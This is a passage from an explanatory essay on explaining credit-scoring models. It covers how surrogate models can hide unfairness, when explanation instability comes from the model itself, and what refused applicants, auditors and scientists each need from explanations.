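The Default Credit result means little, because there was hardly any gap to hide. The other results are more worrying, especially since the surrogates also worked on people they weren't designed for. The surrogates often matched other models too. One surrogate on Adult Income agreed with 95% of the decisions of the neural network it copied, and with 93 to 95% of those of three other models.

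A surrogate's overall agreement with the deployed model is a weak test of fairness because the disagreements can be concentrated in one group. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, a surrogate that matches 95% of all decisions can get half of the minority's decisions wrong, which is enough to hide a difference of 50 percentage points in approval rates between groups.

Measuring agreement separately for each group would expose this surrogate, which matches 100% of the majority's decisions and 50% of the minority's. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this check, but notes that an imperfect surrogate will inevitably show some difference in agreement between groups and that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely. A surrogate can also pass the check and mislead. If it changes 5% of the minority's decisions from refusal to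 approval and 5% of the majority's from approval to refusal, it agrees with 95% of decisions in both groups but understates the gap in approval rates by 10 percentage points.

Any measurement also depends on the people it covers. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a single simplified model can't stay faithful for every population. Suppose a surrogate's average loss is within 0.01 of the underlying model's on the training data, but 0.5 higher in some rare group. By the theorem's formula, the rare group needs to make up (0.1 + 0.01)/0.5, or 22%, of the population to raise the surrogate's excess loss to at least 0.1. A bank could easily cause such a shift by starting to advertise to new customers.

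A small gap therefore supports only a claim about what was measured, and only for the people it was measured on. A claim about the reasons for a decision on an applicant requires comparing the two models' attributions as well as their decisions, as described in the section on what else retraining changes.

### When the instability belongs to the model

Making an explanation more stable can hide a fault in the model. Subhash and colleagues pointed out that a faithful explanation of a model that changes quickly may also have to change quickly. In the table below, a bank scores applicants with the rippled function $x+0.1\sin(50x)$, where $x$ is income on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.1.

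| Income | Score | Decision | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.131 | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| 0.063 | 0.063 | Refuse | −4 | 1 |
| 0.094 | −0.006 | Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| 0.126 | 0.126 | Approve | 6 | 1 |

The bank approves the first applicant and refuses the third, who earns three times as much. SmoothGrad gives everyone the same score of 1, which suggests that more income always helps. The plain gradient correctly shows that a small raise would lower the second applicant's score with the bank. Because of the trade-off that Tan and Tian proved for SmoothGrad, its explanations can mislead applicants in practice.

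Hancox-Li took unstable explanations as a reason to doubt that LIME and SHAP capture how a model works, but here the instability comes from the model itself.

Instability can also come from the explanation method, as it does when software estimates SHAP from a small sample. A developer can find the source by explaining the same application several times, then running the deployed model on a series of similar applications. If only the explanations vary, a larger sample will make them more stable without changing the model. If the decisions flip back and forth, as in the table, the model itself needs repair.

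### The refused applicant

A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model used to refuse her. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the information must concern the individual case, so general principles aren't enough.

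An explanation averaged over many models could easily fail these requirements. If the bank's model uses taxes and the averaged explanation also lists income, the bank would cite a factor it never scored. Averaging and retraining help only applicants whom the bank judges with the averaged or retrained model. The bank can also show an applicant the scores from several explanation methods, labelling each set instead of averaging them.

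The CJEU also suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The bank can calculate this from the deployed model, without a substitute. The applicant from the first section scored 1 and needed 5. Each $10,000 of debt subtracts 3 points and each $10,000 of income adds 2, so she would have qualified with about $13,300 less debt or $20,000 more income.

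If the model is complicated, the bank should test similar applications too. Günther and colleagues proved that the applicant can infer nothing about nearby applications from one altered application with a different outcome, unless she knows that it is the closest such application or that the model is simple.

### The auditor

An auditor also needs the deployed model and should run it directly. The auditor can then calculate approval rates for men and women from the model's decisions, without using an explanation. If the company offers a surrogate as evidence, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among surrogates that have high agreement with the model. If some of them look much fairer than the model, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

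None of the repairs can replace this check. Smoothing could hide erratic decisions, and a retrained copy could lack the fault the auditor is looking for. Hancox-Li argued that accountability should cover how a company developed its model as well as the model itself. The auditor should therefore also ask which equally accurate models the company rejected, and why.

### The scientist

A scientist who studies why people default on loans can learn from models that no bank ever deployed. A model ensemble is the right repair for her, especially if it combines different kinds of model trained on separately collected data. Relying on the most accurate model alone is risky. Using 35 datasets, *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) compared the best model's curve for a feature's effect with a combined curve from all the models that were nearly as good. When there were many such models, the combined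 result tended to cover the best model's curve poorly.

An applicant needs to avoid false leads because she will act on them. But as Subhash and colleagues noted, a scientist may prefer a few false leads, which she can rule out, to missing a real one. The scientist should therefore also look at patterns that only some of the good models found, and test them on new data.
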